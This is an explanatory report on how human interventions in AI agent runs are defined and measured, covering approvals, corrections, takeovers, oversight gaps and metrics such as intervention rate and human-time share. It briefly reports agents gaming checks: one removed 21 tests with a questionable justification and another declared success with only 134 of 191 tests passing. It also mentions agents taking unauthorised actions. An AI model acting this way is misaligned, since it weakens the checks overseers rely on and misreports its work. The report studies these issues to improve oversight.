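# Human involvement in AI agent workflows: how it is measured and which interventions could be automated

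## Agents, runs and human interventions

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a code editor, a web browser or a company's database, to carry out a task over several steps. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a similar definition. It found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool use it sampled from agents run by Anthropic's customers. People still write the task, allow or refuse particular actions, answer questions, correct mistakes and judge the result. Researchers and companies have begun to count and time these contributions, but the counts mean little unless the terms are used consistently.

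### One task, from request to accepted change

Suppose a developer at a clinic wants the booking website to email patients the day before an appointment, so she gives a coding agent a three-sentence description of the feature. The *run* lasts from then until someone accepts the finished change or gives up on it. Writing the description is human work too, but it needs to be timed separately. An hour spent on a careful brief may lead to a run with no interruptions, and leaving out that hour would make the agent look more independent than it was.

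The agent reads the site's code, then stops to ask which time zone defines "the day before", because the clinic has patients in two. The developer answers. Her answer is an *intervention*, meaning any human input during a run that permits, informs, corrects or replaces what the agent does. It also marks the boundary of a *turn*, a stretch of agent work between two points at which the agent stops or a person speaks to it. Anthropic times turns for Claude Code, its coding agent, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, it asks something, or the user interrupts.

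The agent's question was an *escalation*, a question or decision that an agent passes up to a person or another agent because it cannot or will not settle the matter itself. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Reboot, a system in which several agents rewrite C programs in Rust, a language with stronger protection against memory errors. Across six programs the agents raised 125 escalations. Another agent, standing in for the user, settled 96 of them, and the other 29 reached a person. Only those 29 count as interventions, so anyone comparing two systems has to know whether the figure for each is all escalations or only those that reached a person.

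In the clinic example, the agent proposes adding a column to the live database, and its settings require a person's permission first. When the developer gives permission, that is an *approval*, an intervention in which a person allows or refuses an action the agent proposes. Ten minutes later, she sees in the log that the agent is writing a scheduling program from scratch, although the site already has one. She interrupts to tell it so, which is a *correction*. Then the emails come out garbled in one old mail program. The agent tries four fixes without success, and she finishes the template by hand, which is a *takeover*.

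The review comes last. The time a person needs to decide whether an agent's output is good enough is its *verification cost*, and like the writing of the task it needs to be timed separately. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) sorts the ways people judged finished agent runs into checks of the output, checks of the workflow and cross-checks, which participants often combined. In one test case, the agent had read a set of existing reviews but failed to use them to filter out old ones before updating a spreadsheet, and a spreadsheet with that fault can look complete.

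### What the person supplies

The developer contributed something different at each of these points. Her answer about time zones supplied information that she knew but that wasn't in the code. Her repair of the template supplied skill. Her approval of the database change supplied permission, which the agent needed even though it may have had more information about the change than she did, and which a more capable agent would also have needed. Her review supplied a judgement of quality. A missing fact can go into a file that the agent reads next time, and a better model may have the missing skill, but the agent will need permission until the database's owner decides otherwise.

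Requests also reach people in different ways. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around agents, lists three: a rule fixed in advance requires a review, an agent is uncertain and asks, or a coordinating program detects odd behaviour or rising costs. The clinic example adds a fourth, in which a person happens to be looking.

*Atria Dawn* (2026), a technical report on a model of the same name, includes a study of how the model's developers used agents to build it. The study asked participants to recall the most consequential difficulty in each task, and got usable answers for 588 tasks. When people helped, they nearly always guided the agent instead of doing its work themselves. In 35.2% of these tasks, a person got the work moving again by adding context or clarifying the requirements, and in 34.7% by diagnosing the problem or changing the method. People edited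 part of the work themselves in 3.2% and took it over in 0.7%. Agents recovered on their own in 23.0%.

That result comes from one project and relies on memory. The question was also about difficulties, so the answers would rarely include routine approvals. Still, the records separate who proposes from who decides, which a plain count would merge. An agent can generate most of the options in a project while making few of the choices. The most common pattern in decisions about methods and parameters, at 55.4%, was a human selecting an AI proposal. Humans made the final choice in 85.5% of all decisions about methods and parameters and in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope.

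### Steering and oversight

Interventions also differ in purpose. *Steering* means getting the result one wants, and *oversight* means catching and stopping harm. The answer about time zones and the remark about the existing scheduler were steering. The approval of the database change was oversight, because the person could have stopped the agent there if it had been about to delete the appointments table.

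One intervention can be both steering and oversight. When Reboot was translating mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, from C to Rust, it used one agent to keep the Rust tests in line with the C tests. That agent removed 21 tests, claiming that they depended on features the program did not yet support. The user rejected this and ordered the work redone. The message was steering because it restored work the user wanted done. It was also oversight because later checks of the translation relied on those tests, and without them, mistakes in the code they covered could have gone unnoticed.

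Some papers define oversight more broadly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the extent to which someone understands a research process and exercises informed control over it to produce desired outputs, which includes most steering. *Agent-Native Applications* also counts clarifying intent as a reason for human oversight. The broader definition suits those papers, but the narrow one works better for counting interventions, because a falling count means different things for steering and for oversight. Hardly anyone would miss answering questions that the agent could have looked up. The benefits of oversight come rarely and are hard to judge from a log. If nobody refused an approval request for a month, the reviews may have been a waste of time, or the agent may have made no bad proposals that month.

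People sometimes drop oversight for reasons unrelated to its value. Many researchers in the *Atria Dawn* project ran their agents in modes that skip permission requests so that long runs would not stall. "Convenience, rather than any deliberate allocation of authority," set the boundary in practice, according to their report.

A person who skips approvals can still oversee an agent by watching it and interrupting. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being in a position to step in when it matters, and that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anything safer. This is plausible for code, which Anthropic notes is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release. It adds that the shift away from approvals may be slower where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. Anthropic also has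 a commercial interest in this view, since it sells the agent and fewer approvals make it more useful to buyers.

### Reducible and necessary interventions

In industrial automation, "intervention" has a narrower meaning. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes it as a temporary change to an automated process, after which the automation resumes. His example is a self-parking car. The driver can pause it while a group of children passes, steer briefly by hand to spare the ground around a tree, or make it turn earlier this one time. Herrmann regards these as exceptions, and says that if users have to intervene routinely, the system should be reconfigured or replaced.

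That standard fits some interventions and not others. An intervention is *reducible* if a change to the agent, its instructions or its tools could remove it without making the result worse. When Reboot was translating awk, a text-processing language, an agent declared success with 134 of 191 tests passing, and the user had to reply that all of them must pass. The managing agent could have enforced that requirement by rule.

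An intervention is *necessary* if it supplies something the system cannot, or something that a rule or an owner reserves for a person. In the translation of picoc, a small C interpreter, the agents encountered the operating-system call fork, which Rust programmers generally regard as unsafe. The user chose to forbid it and accept that the new program would differ from the old one there.

Wang and colleagues put design decisions of this sort in a separate category. One of them acted as the user throughout, and they note that a different user might have chosen differently. Many real cases are harder to classify than these two.

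### Who wants the numbers

Employers have the most direct interest, because a firm that gives work to agents needs to know how many people it still takes to run them and what skills those people need. The number of questions an agent asks helps show how many people are needed, and the content of the questions helps show which skills. Anthropic studied the skills question in a separate analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Among other things, it examined whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. If they can, a firm might staff such work quite differently.

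Developers of agents treat an intervention much like a fault report. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes routing every request for human input through one shared component instead of writing approval steps into each application. Part of the appeal is that this would leave a record of people's decisions. If people keep approving similar actions, Cheng and Cheng suggest, the decision may be safe to automate, and frequent overrides may call for tighter limits or a better model. Repeated approval is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because past approvals reveal little about whether a later proposal will be bad.

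The third interest is in AI research itself. AI companies use agents to build their next models, and Chan and colleagues want to know how far this has gone and whether human control is keeping up. They call the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets the *oversight gap*. Automation could narrow this gap, for example by freeing researchers' time for checking or by providing better monitoring tools, or widen it, because agents produce more code and experiments for people to review in each hour. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how researchers divide their time, which permissions AI systems hold and how much companies rely on AI in high-stakes decisions. They also recommend that governments develop confidential channels for reporting some of these figures. A policymaker considering a legal minimum of human involvement would need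 such data to decide where to set it.

No one has yet said what level of AI automation or oversight should cause alarm. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticizes the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose for lacking a clear threshold at which automation becomes excessive. It makes the same criticism of company reporting. Anthropic, for example, has published figures on the role of AI in its development work and on its ability to oversee and intervene in what its agents do, but without a threshold at which those figures would trigger a limit.

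### From levels of automation to Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers were grading machines by how much they leave to people long before language models existed. A ten-level scale that engineers still cite comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms and examined how the operator's role changes with the degree of automation. At the lowest level, the person does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. At the highest, the computer determines whether to do the job at all and whether to inform anyone. Users of coding agents today face a choice that matches two of the middle levels. At one, the computer acts only if the person approves, and at the next, it gives notice of the action in time for the person to stop it.

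Later scales grade other things. One by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), cited by Anthropic, has five levels named for the user's role, from operator to observer. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score the code that runs an agent, without executing it, for the agent's potential impact and the oversight built around it. Cheng and Cheng use a coarser division from earlier work, which separates systems where the person decides and AI assists from "human in the loop" systems proper, where AI drives the process and calls on people selectively.

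An autonomy level describes a system's design, but two teams can use the same design very differently. One may read every line the agent writes while the other leaves it running unattended. Anthropic makes a related point when it describes autonomy as emerging from a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product. It is therefore useful to count what people do in actual runs as well as classify the system they use.

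An influential warning about such counts, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), predates the systems they cover and is about process plants and aircraft cockpits. It observes that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate." The operator must then check that the automatic system works and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it does not.

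Monitoring and takeover are both harder than they sound. Takeover requires skills that fade without use, at a moment when something has already gone wrong and the operator needs to be better than average. The operator also needs a feel for the current state of the plant. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get it, but an operator called in suddenly has no such time. On monitoring, Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. It is also odd to ask a person to check a machine that was installed because it does the job better than they do. She concluded that automation can make the difficult parts of the work more difficult by taking away the easy parts, and that the most successful systems, which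 rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the resulting jobs as having very high responsibility and very little to do. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) examined case studies from three fields that depend on critical technology to find where the ironies of automation persisted.

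The argument applies only partly to AI agents. Bainbridge was concerned above all with processes that cannot easily stop, such as an aircraft in flight, and accepted that a system should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. A coding agent can usually wait until its user has read the log. Agents also leave long written records, which Chan and colleagues note can make their work easier to audit than a person's. The concern about losing skills still applies, because skills can be lost without an emergency. Chan and colleagues worry that researchers who no longer work directly on their systems and code will lose the detailed understanding they need to spot errors. Pausing an agent lets them regain that understanding only if they have the time, and still have the background, to rebuild it.

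## Counting interventions and human time

In a hypothetical example, a firm gives an agent 100 tasks that would each take an employee 60 minutes without it. Staff write the tasks, step in when needed during the runs and review every result, and the firm records the time they spend on all of this.

| What people do | Times | Minutes each | Minutes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the task | 100 | 5 | 500 |
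| Approve an action | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Answer a question | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Correct the agent | 40 | 8 | 320 |
| Take over | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Review the result | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Total | | | 2,600 |

The four middle rows are interventions, 310 in all. Two measures follow directly from the table:

- *Intervention rate* = interventions ÷ runs = 310 ÷ 100 = 3.1.
- *Human-time share* = human minutes spent with the agent ÷ minutes the same work takes people without it = 2,600 ÷ 6,000 = 43%.

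Approvals are 65% of the interventions but only 4% of the human minutes. If the firm stopped requiring them, its intervention rate would fall from 3.1 to 1.1 and its human-time share from 43% to 42%. If it published only the intervention rate, it could claim to have cut human involvement by almost two-thirds, even though its staff would spend nearly as much time on the work as before. Halving review time would cut the human-time share to 35% but leave the intervention rate at 3.1, because the rate excludes review and the writing of tasks, which together take 58% of the human minutes.

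The intervention rate is still useful because it shows how often somebody has to be available, which matters a lot if the agent sits idle until they reply. The human-time share tracks the firm's wage costs more closely. Fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep working at once, depends on both.

### What counts as one intervention

Calculating an intervention rate requires a log of interventions and a rule for what counts as one. Researchers use similar names for quite different rules.

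*Wink* (2026), a paper on helping coding agents recover from their own misbehaviour, counts engineer interventions per session. A session can hold several tasks or a fraction of one, so the same amount of help gives a lower figure if people open a new session for each small request. *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that are supposed to improve from one task to the next, reports a "User Intervention Rate" that is actually a count of manual corrections, rollbacks and other interventions that the user starts. For the invented firm, this count would presumably exclude approvals and questions, because the agent starts those, and the figure would be about 0.5 per run instead of 3.1.

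In robotics, "intervention rate" can mean a share of time. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, defines it as the proportion of time steps in a run when an intervention is active, averaged over runs. A run with one long intervention can therefore have the same rate as a run with fifty brief ones. The definition includes moments when the robot itself stops or asks for help, so the rate depends largely on how uncertain the robot must be before it asks. The survey recommends publishing the details of how the robot decides to ask alongside the rate.

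In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to each do 20 tasks in a web browser together with an agent. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and participants chose the other ten. They count each unbroken stretch of steps under the person's control as one intervention, so five clicks in a row count once. The intervention frequency is the number of interventions divided by the total number of human and agent steps.

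They also calculate a *handback rate*, the share of interventions after which the agent takes at least one more step. This is a simple way to separate corrections from takeovers, but it misclassifies an intervention as a takeover when a person steps in only to make the last click of a task, because the agent has no further step to take.

Guo and colleagues sorted their participants into four groups using these measures and the timing of interventions within a run. Some people almost never intervened, while others intervened often and traded control with the agent for much of the task. The groups are rough, since there were only 20 participants and the researchers fixed the number of groups at four. But everyone used the same agent, so the intervention rate depends partly on the user. A firm that changes its agent and its staff at the same time therefore can't tell which change affected the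 rate.

### Untouched runs and the time between interventions

An average of 3.1 interventions per run could describe a hundred runs with about three each, or a few troublesome runs and many quiet ones. The *share of runs with no intervention* helps to tell these apart:

*untouched share = runs with no intervention ÷ all runs*

Calculating the share of runs with no intervention requires a clear start and end for each run and a way to match every intervention to a run. In the invented firm, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. Each of the ten takeovers ends a different run, so at least ten runs, or 10%, had an intervention. The other 300 interventions could all have happened in those same ten runs, or they could have been spread across every run.

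A half-minute approval lowers the share of runs without human intervention as much as a 50-minute takeover does. The share also depends heavily on task length. If an agent has a 10% chance of needing help in any hour of work, 90% of its one-hour runs will need no help, but only about 35% of its ten-hour runs will. The agent is equally reliable in both cases, and a firm could raise the share just by splitting long jobs into short ones.

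The *time between interventions* avoids that problem because it counts hours of work:

*mean time between interventions = time the agent spends working ÷ interventions*

Suppose the invented agent works for 40 minutes on each task. It then averages about 13 minutes of work between interventions, or 36 minutes if the firm drops approvals. Calculating this requires a record of when the agent was working, excluding time spent waiting for a reply. The total has to include runs with no intervention, because they contain some of the longest stretches of independent work. Turn length is a related but different measure, since some turns end without an intervention.

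The mean time between interventions depends on how fast the agent works. An agent that works at half the speed and needs the same help would go 26 minutes between interventions and look twice as independent. The mean also hides clustering. Five questions in the first ten minutes and then none for two hours are much less disruptive than a question about every 26 minutes, though the means are about the same.

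### Human steps as a share of all steps

Another measure is the number of human steps divided by the total number of human and agent steps. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Human Intervention Rate. Its 397 benchmark tasks cover six areas: retail, telecom and airline customer service, coding, research and bargaining. The agent works with a simulated person (GPT-4.1) who may have facts, preferences or approval authority that the agent lacks.

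The human share of steps falls when the agent takes more steps, even if the person does the same work. If a person contributes 2 steps to a run of 10, the share is 20%. If another agent takes 98 steps on the same task and the person again contributes 2, the share is 2%. The second agent may have been more thorough, or it may have retried a failing command many times. Steps also vary in size, since typing "yes" and rewriting a page can each count as one.

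Wu and colleagues describe the measure as one of cost and intensity, and point out that a higher value does not necessarily mean better performance. Their results also show that it can barely change when performance changes a lot. When they varied only the simulated person's manner, for example by having them bargain cooperatively or aggressively, the human share of steps changed by at most four percentage points in any of the six areas, while the success rate in bargaining changed by 63 points.

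Step shares also depend on the denominator. Guo and colleagues define intervention intensity as human steps divided by agent steps, but elsewhere they describe it as the percentage of human actions. On their standard tasks, people took 1.6 steps on average and the agent took 7.1, which gives 18% if the denominator is all steps and 23% if it is agent steps only. They report 21.6%. Their totals for the whole dataset, 1,476 human steps and 2,748 agent steps, give a human share of 35%. Wu and colleagues report 32% for GPT-4.1 on coding tasks in one place and 22% in another, apparently under the same setting. The likeliest explanation is that the counts treat different things as steps. Whatever the reason, step shares from different papers are hard to compare.

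### Human time and its baseline

The human-time share needs two inputs, and both are hard to get. The numerator is the time of everyone involved, including the person who wrote the brief and the colleague who glanced at the result. It is unclear whether it should also include time spent watching the agent. On the standard web tasks, Guo and colleagues timed the agent's steps at 93.1 seconds per task and the human steps at 23.9, so the person was active for about a fifth of the session. A two-minute task leaves no time to do anything else, so the person probably watched the agent for most of the other 93 seconds. If watching counts, human time is close to the full 117 seconds. During a three-hour run the person may well leave, so the agent's whole running time should not be counted as watching.

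The denominator of the human-time share is the time people take to do the same work without the agent. Small errors in this estimate matter a good deal. The share for the invented tasks is 58% if they take 45 minutes each instead of 60, and 29% if they take 90. A firm can ask staff to estimate the time, look up how long similar jobs took last year, or randomly assign some tasks to people working without the agent and time them. Random assignment gives the most trustworthy answer, but the firm has to pay for a lot of slower work.

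Some tasks have no sensible baseline. A developer who asks an agent for twelve prototypes might never have built more than one by hand. Dividing her hours by the time twelve would have taken gives a tiny human-time share, although she may have spent more time on prototypes that week than ever before. Reporting total human minutes alongside the share would show any such increase. The share also counts everyone's minutes equally, so it would stay the same if a firm moved an hour of review from a trainee to its most senior engineer.

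### Scales of human agency

Some researchers grade the whole interaction instead of counting interventions. Shao and colleagues introduced the Human Agency Scale in 2025, which has five levels. At H1 the AI acts alone, at H2 it needs minimal human input, at H3 the two are equal partners, at H4 the person leads and the AI assists, and at H5 the person has complete control. Wu and colleagues use the same five levels as settings that determine in advance what a simulated person can do.

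Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, applied the scale to 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. They placed 72% at H4 and 18.2% at H1 or H2. The levels differed greatly by task, with 58.7% of conversations about creating presentation slides at H1 or H2. The sample covered ordinary chats and left out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent products, so the 72% does not show how people work with agents on long runs.

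A scale needs only a transcript and a person or model to rate it, so it is easy to apply to very different kinds of work, which is hard to do with step counts. But the levels only rank runs and don't measure the distance between them. If half of a firm's runs are at H1 and half at H5, the average is H3, "equal partnership," which describes none of them. Human time can also vary enormously within a level, since a person can lead for two minutes or for two days. A rater might well put all 100 invented tasks at H2 both before and after the firm halved its review time.

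### Where the data come from

Most counts of interventions come from logs that the agent's software keeps. The browser tool in the study by Guo and colleagues recorded each action with its time, a snapshot of the page, and whether the person or the agent took it. Logs are easy to collect and record exactly what happens inside the tool, but they capture very little of the user's thinking and reading. If an agent asks a question at 10:00 and the user answers at 10:40, the log is the same whether she spent the forty minutes weighing the answer or doing something else. Similarly, an approval given after twenty minutes of careful reading can leave the same single entry as one given without looking.

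Logs also don't record review that happens elsewhere, such as when someone opens the finished spreadsheet the next morning or shows it to a colleague. Shao and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their chat data, since people may edit the output after the conversation ends.

The time people lose switching between tasks is not recorded. In the invented firm, 200 approvals took 100 minutes. If the person also needed two minutes after each one to get back to their previous task, approvals would take 500 minutes. The human-time share would rise from 43% to 50%, and approvals would rise from 4% to 17% of human time. So the claim that approvals hardly matter to human time holds only if people lose almost no time to interruptions.

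*Models that label transcripts.* Shao and colleagues had a quarter of a million conversations, too many to read, so they used Clio, an Anthropic system in which a model labels each conversation and researchers see only grouped results. To check the labels, the team took ten conversations from a public dataset for each category and compared its own judgement with that of a small Claude model. They agreed 56% of the time at first, and the team rewrote the instructions until agreement on those conversations reached 100%. That final figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team tested the instructions on the same conversations it had used to revise them. Ten conversations per category is also a small sample, since a labeller that is wrong a quarter of the time would get ten fresh ones right about once in eighteen tries. A further check on 10,000 conversations tested whether the labels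 varied from one conversation to the next, not whether they were correct.

Wu and colleagues also use a model as judge, for example to decide whether the agent used a person's feedback. The judge looks at no more than the next five agent steps, so feedback that the agent acts on later counts as ignored. GPT-4.1 was the judge, the simulated person and one of the agents under test. Wu and colleagues tried three other models as the person, on 60 tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The agent's success rate rose from 15% alone to between 27% and 40% with help, depending on which model played the person. GPT-4.1 remained the judge throughout. Because the person was simulated, the experiments could not measure human time.

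*Time tracking.* Chan and colleagues propose software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. Some categories cover research, such as writing code, designing experiments and reading papers. Others cover work with AI, which includes directing coding assistants, reviewing their output and debugging their behaviour. Companies would report the median and mean share of time spent in each category and track changes. Chan and colleagues would regard a shift from research activities to work with AI as strong evidence that automation is under way.

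Time tracking would capture much of the reading and reviewing that event logs miss, but not thinking away from the screen or mental effort. Chan and colleagues note that an hour of reviewing AI output may be more tiring than the hour of work it replaced. Shares of time can also shift because the company has changed its priorities. The tracking software still has to be written, and staff may object to it. Even if a researcher is known to spend 40% of her week directing and reviewing agents, that alone doesn't show whether she gets half a week's work out of them or a month's. Calculating a human-time share from such data would still require the baseline.

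Surveys are the easiest way to estimate the baseline. Chan and colleagues suggest questions such as how many hours a week AI tools save on a given kind of task. People may overstate a tool's benefit while it is new, then understate it once they are used to it and expect more. They may also stop mentioning a task that AI has fully taken over, because they no longer think of it as part of their job. A question about savings on existing tasks will also miss new tasks, such as reading agents' logs.

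### Success, rescue and difficulty

These measures mean little without a success rate. An agent that never asks anything and never waits for permission has an intervention rate of zero, whatever the quality of its work. In Wu and colleagues' research tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 relied on the person for only 10.9% of steps, the lowest figure in the comparison. It delivered a result in 87% of the 30 tasks but passed none of them, having finished too early without consulting the person enough. On coding tasks, people supplied 41% of the steps for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, but it passed only 1.7% of the tasks, the same as it did alone. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would score differently, but any model could fail in either way.

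Poor results can add to human time. Suppose the invented firm's agent guesses instead of asking questions. The intervention rate falls from 3.1 to 2.5, which would look like an improvement to someone who measured only interventions, and the firm saves 180 minutes. But if the guesses ruin ten results that people then have to redo from scratch, at 60 minutes each, human time rises by 420 minutes overall and the human-time share goes from 43% to 50%.

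Wu and colleagues have a measure of what human participation adds, the *rescue rate*. They run each task once with the agent alone and once with the simulated person available, and calculate:

*rescue rate = tasks that fail alone and succeed with a person ÷ tasks that fail alone*

GPT-4.1 failed 26 of the 30 research tasks alone. With a person's help, it succeeded on 17 of those 26, a rescue rate of 65%. Its average rescue rate across all six areas was 28%, compared with 0.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, which could make little use of help. A low rescue rate can mean either that people can't help with the remaining failures or that the agent can't act on what people tell it, so it is ambiguous unless reported with the agent's success rate alone.

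The rescue rate also leaves out tasks that the agent completes alone but fails with a person. GPT-4.1 completed 5 of 31 airline tasks alone and 3 with a person. Adding the person led to failure on four of the five tasks it had completed alone, but the rescue rate was still 7.7% because it completed two of the 26 it had failed alone. With one run per task, some of this could be chance, and the agent might have completed some of the rescued tasks on a second solo attempt. In a separate comparison, the simulated person volunteered information at a fixed point instead of mostly waiting for the agent to ask. With this change, 27 coding and research tasks went from failure to success and 13 went from success to failure. A model that reviewed those 13 attributed seven to the person speaking up too early and six to redundant or distracting input.

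The type of participation also affects how well an agent performs, which is a reason to publish counts by type. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 with one type of human participation at a time. On tasks that included an action requiring permission, it took no unauthorised actions when only approvals were available. With only questions or only feedback, it stayed within its permissions in about half of the tasks. On tasks where the person had a missing fact, questions worked best, turning 48% of failures into successes, compared with 33% for approvals.

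The figures also have to be reported with task difficulty, because people change which tasks they give an agent as it improves. Suppose an agent needs one intervention on an easy task and five on a hard one, and users give it 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. It averages 1.8 interventions per task. A better version needs 0.5 on an easy task and four on a hard one, but users trust it more and give it 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones. The average rises to 3.3, although the new version needs less help with both kinds of task. Reporting separate rates for tasks that take people a short time and tasks that take them a long time would show the improvement.

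A controlled comparison accounts better for differences in task difficulty. *Wink* reports a live test in which one group of coding sessions had the recovery system and another, over the same period, did not. The group with the system had 4.2% fewer interventions per session. Both groups should have faced a similar mix of work, so easier tasks are unlikely to explain the difference. The test's other metrics were failed tool calls, tokens and running time. None of these measures code quality, so the engineers may have stepped in less often without getting better code.

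## How much people still intervene in deployed agents' work

Unlike most measurements of agents in everyday use, the *Wink* test had a comparison group. The companies that sell agents hold most of the logs behind these measurements and choose which figures to publish. University researchers have started collecting sessions from developers willing to share them, and their findings agree with the companies' on some points and conflict on others.

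### Interventions per session and per request

The most direct figure, from Anthropic's February 2026 study, covers the company's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The success figures come from a Claude model that sorted each session into one of four complexity levels and judged whether the task had succeeded.

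The rise in success makes the fall in interventions more believable, since the agent would probably have done worse if people had simply stopped correcting it. But the success rate covers only the hardest of the four levels, while the intervention count appears to be an average over all sessions, so easier sessions may account for much of the fall. Anthropic doesn't say in the post how many sessions or employees the averages cover, or what it counted as an intervention. The users are also unusual because they work for the company that builds the agent and had several months to get better at using it.

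Outside the AI companies, *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) reports how often people intervened in agents' work on banking software. The researchers all work at Zafin, which makes the software, and the agents ran on Zafin's own platform. The study followed 49 feature requests from Zafin's backlog, in two codebases of millions of lines each. People steered, clarified or otherwise stepped in 2.9 times per request on average. The median was 2, so a minority of requests needed much more help than the typical one.

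The platform also let a person review the work at intake, after planning and at the end. Daya and colleagues call the interventions they counted "user-initiated", which suggests that they left these reviews out. If every request had gone through all three reviews and each had counted as an approval, the average would have been 5.9.

The two codebases had similar intervention rates but very different estimated savings. In the pricing software, people intervened 3.0 times per request, and the developers estimated that the agents had saved 38% of the effort. In the software that bankers use to negotiate deals, people intervened 2.6 times per request, and the estimated saving was 76%. If these estimates are right, people still spent 62% of the original effort on the first codebase and 24% on the second. The estimates are rough because they depend on the developers' judgement of how long the work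 would have taken without the agents. Their team leader checked that judgement, but nobody repeated the work by hand to test it. The study also did not measure code quality.

### Turn length

Most stretches of agent work in Claude Code are short. Anthropic found that the median turn lasted around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the months it studied. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It has declined somewhat since mid-January.

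*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a later check from outside the company. It covers almost 18,000 coding agent sessions from more than 700 public code projects whose developers had installed Entire, a tool that logs each session and publishes it with the code. The September 2026 version covers January to September. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, nine in ten lasted less than a minute and a half, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. The median held steady over the period, while the longest turns fluctuated.

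A few long turns can still account for much of an agent's working time. Turns that followed a request to write code averaged 6.3 minutes, far longer than the typical turn, so some must have been very long. Short turns probably keep the user watching, as Guo and colleagues' browser tasks did. In its later study of Claude Code, Anthropic reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and a good part of that is probably human time.

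### Deployment overhang

Anthropic interprets the growth of the longest turns, together with the figures for its own staff, as evidence of a *deployment overhang*, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It reasons that if better models alone explained the longer turns, their length would jump at each release. Instead it rose smoothly, which is consistent with users gradually trusting the same models with more.

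Anthropic also cites METR, a research organisation that estimates the longest task an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. For Claude Opus 4.5 the estimate was nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn was about 42 minutes. The comparison adds little, and Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable. An agent may finish in half an hour what takes a person five hours, so some 42-minute turns may already contain a five-hour task. METR's tasks also have no real consequences, and its figure allows the agent to fail half the time, whereas a developer who would lose a morning to a bad result has good reason to watch the agent more closely.

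Anthropic also mentions more ambitious tasks and product improvements as explanations for the smooth rise. It attributes the decline after mid-January partly to the user base doubling by mid-February and partly to people returning from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If changes in users and projects can shorten the longest turns, they may also have lengthened them in the autumn.

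Many requests are also small. In SWE-chat, the most common specific request was to understand existing code, at 18.2% of prompts. An agent that answers such a question in 20 seconds had no need to work on its own for longer.

The staff figures are the best evidence for the overhang, because people intervened less while the agent did better on the hardest work. But the figures don't show that staff could have intervened even less without getting worse results. Testing that would require giving similar tasks to two groups, telling one to intervene less, and comparing the results.

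The gap between the two numbers has since widened. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported METR's estimate for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "at least" 16 hours. But the longest turns in SWE-chat were not much longer than those Anthropic had measured in January. If the two numbers are comparable, the overhang has more than tripled. It seems at least as likely that turn length is a poor measure of the autonomy people grant, because turns get shorter with faster models and with subagents, which are helper agents that work in parallel.

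### Approvals, interruptions and pushback

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as people shifting from checking each step in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

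If that is right, interventions as a whole fall steeply even though interruptions nearly double. Agents in SWE-chat made almost nine tool calls per prompt. A user who approved every call would intervene about nine times per turn, while a user who approved none and interrupted 9% of turns would intervene about once every eleven turns. Even if only a couple of calls per turn needed approval, the first user would still intervene far more often.

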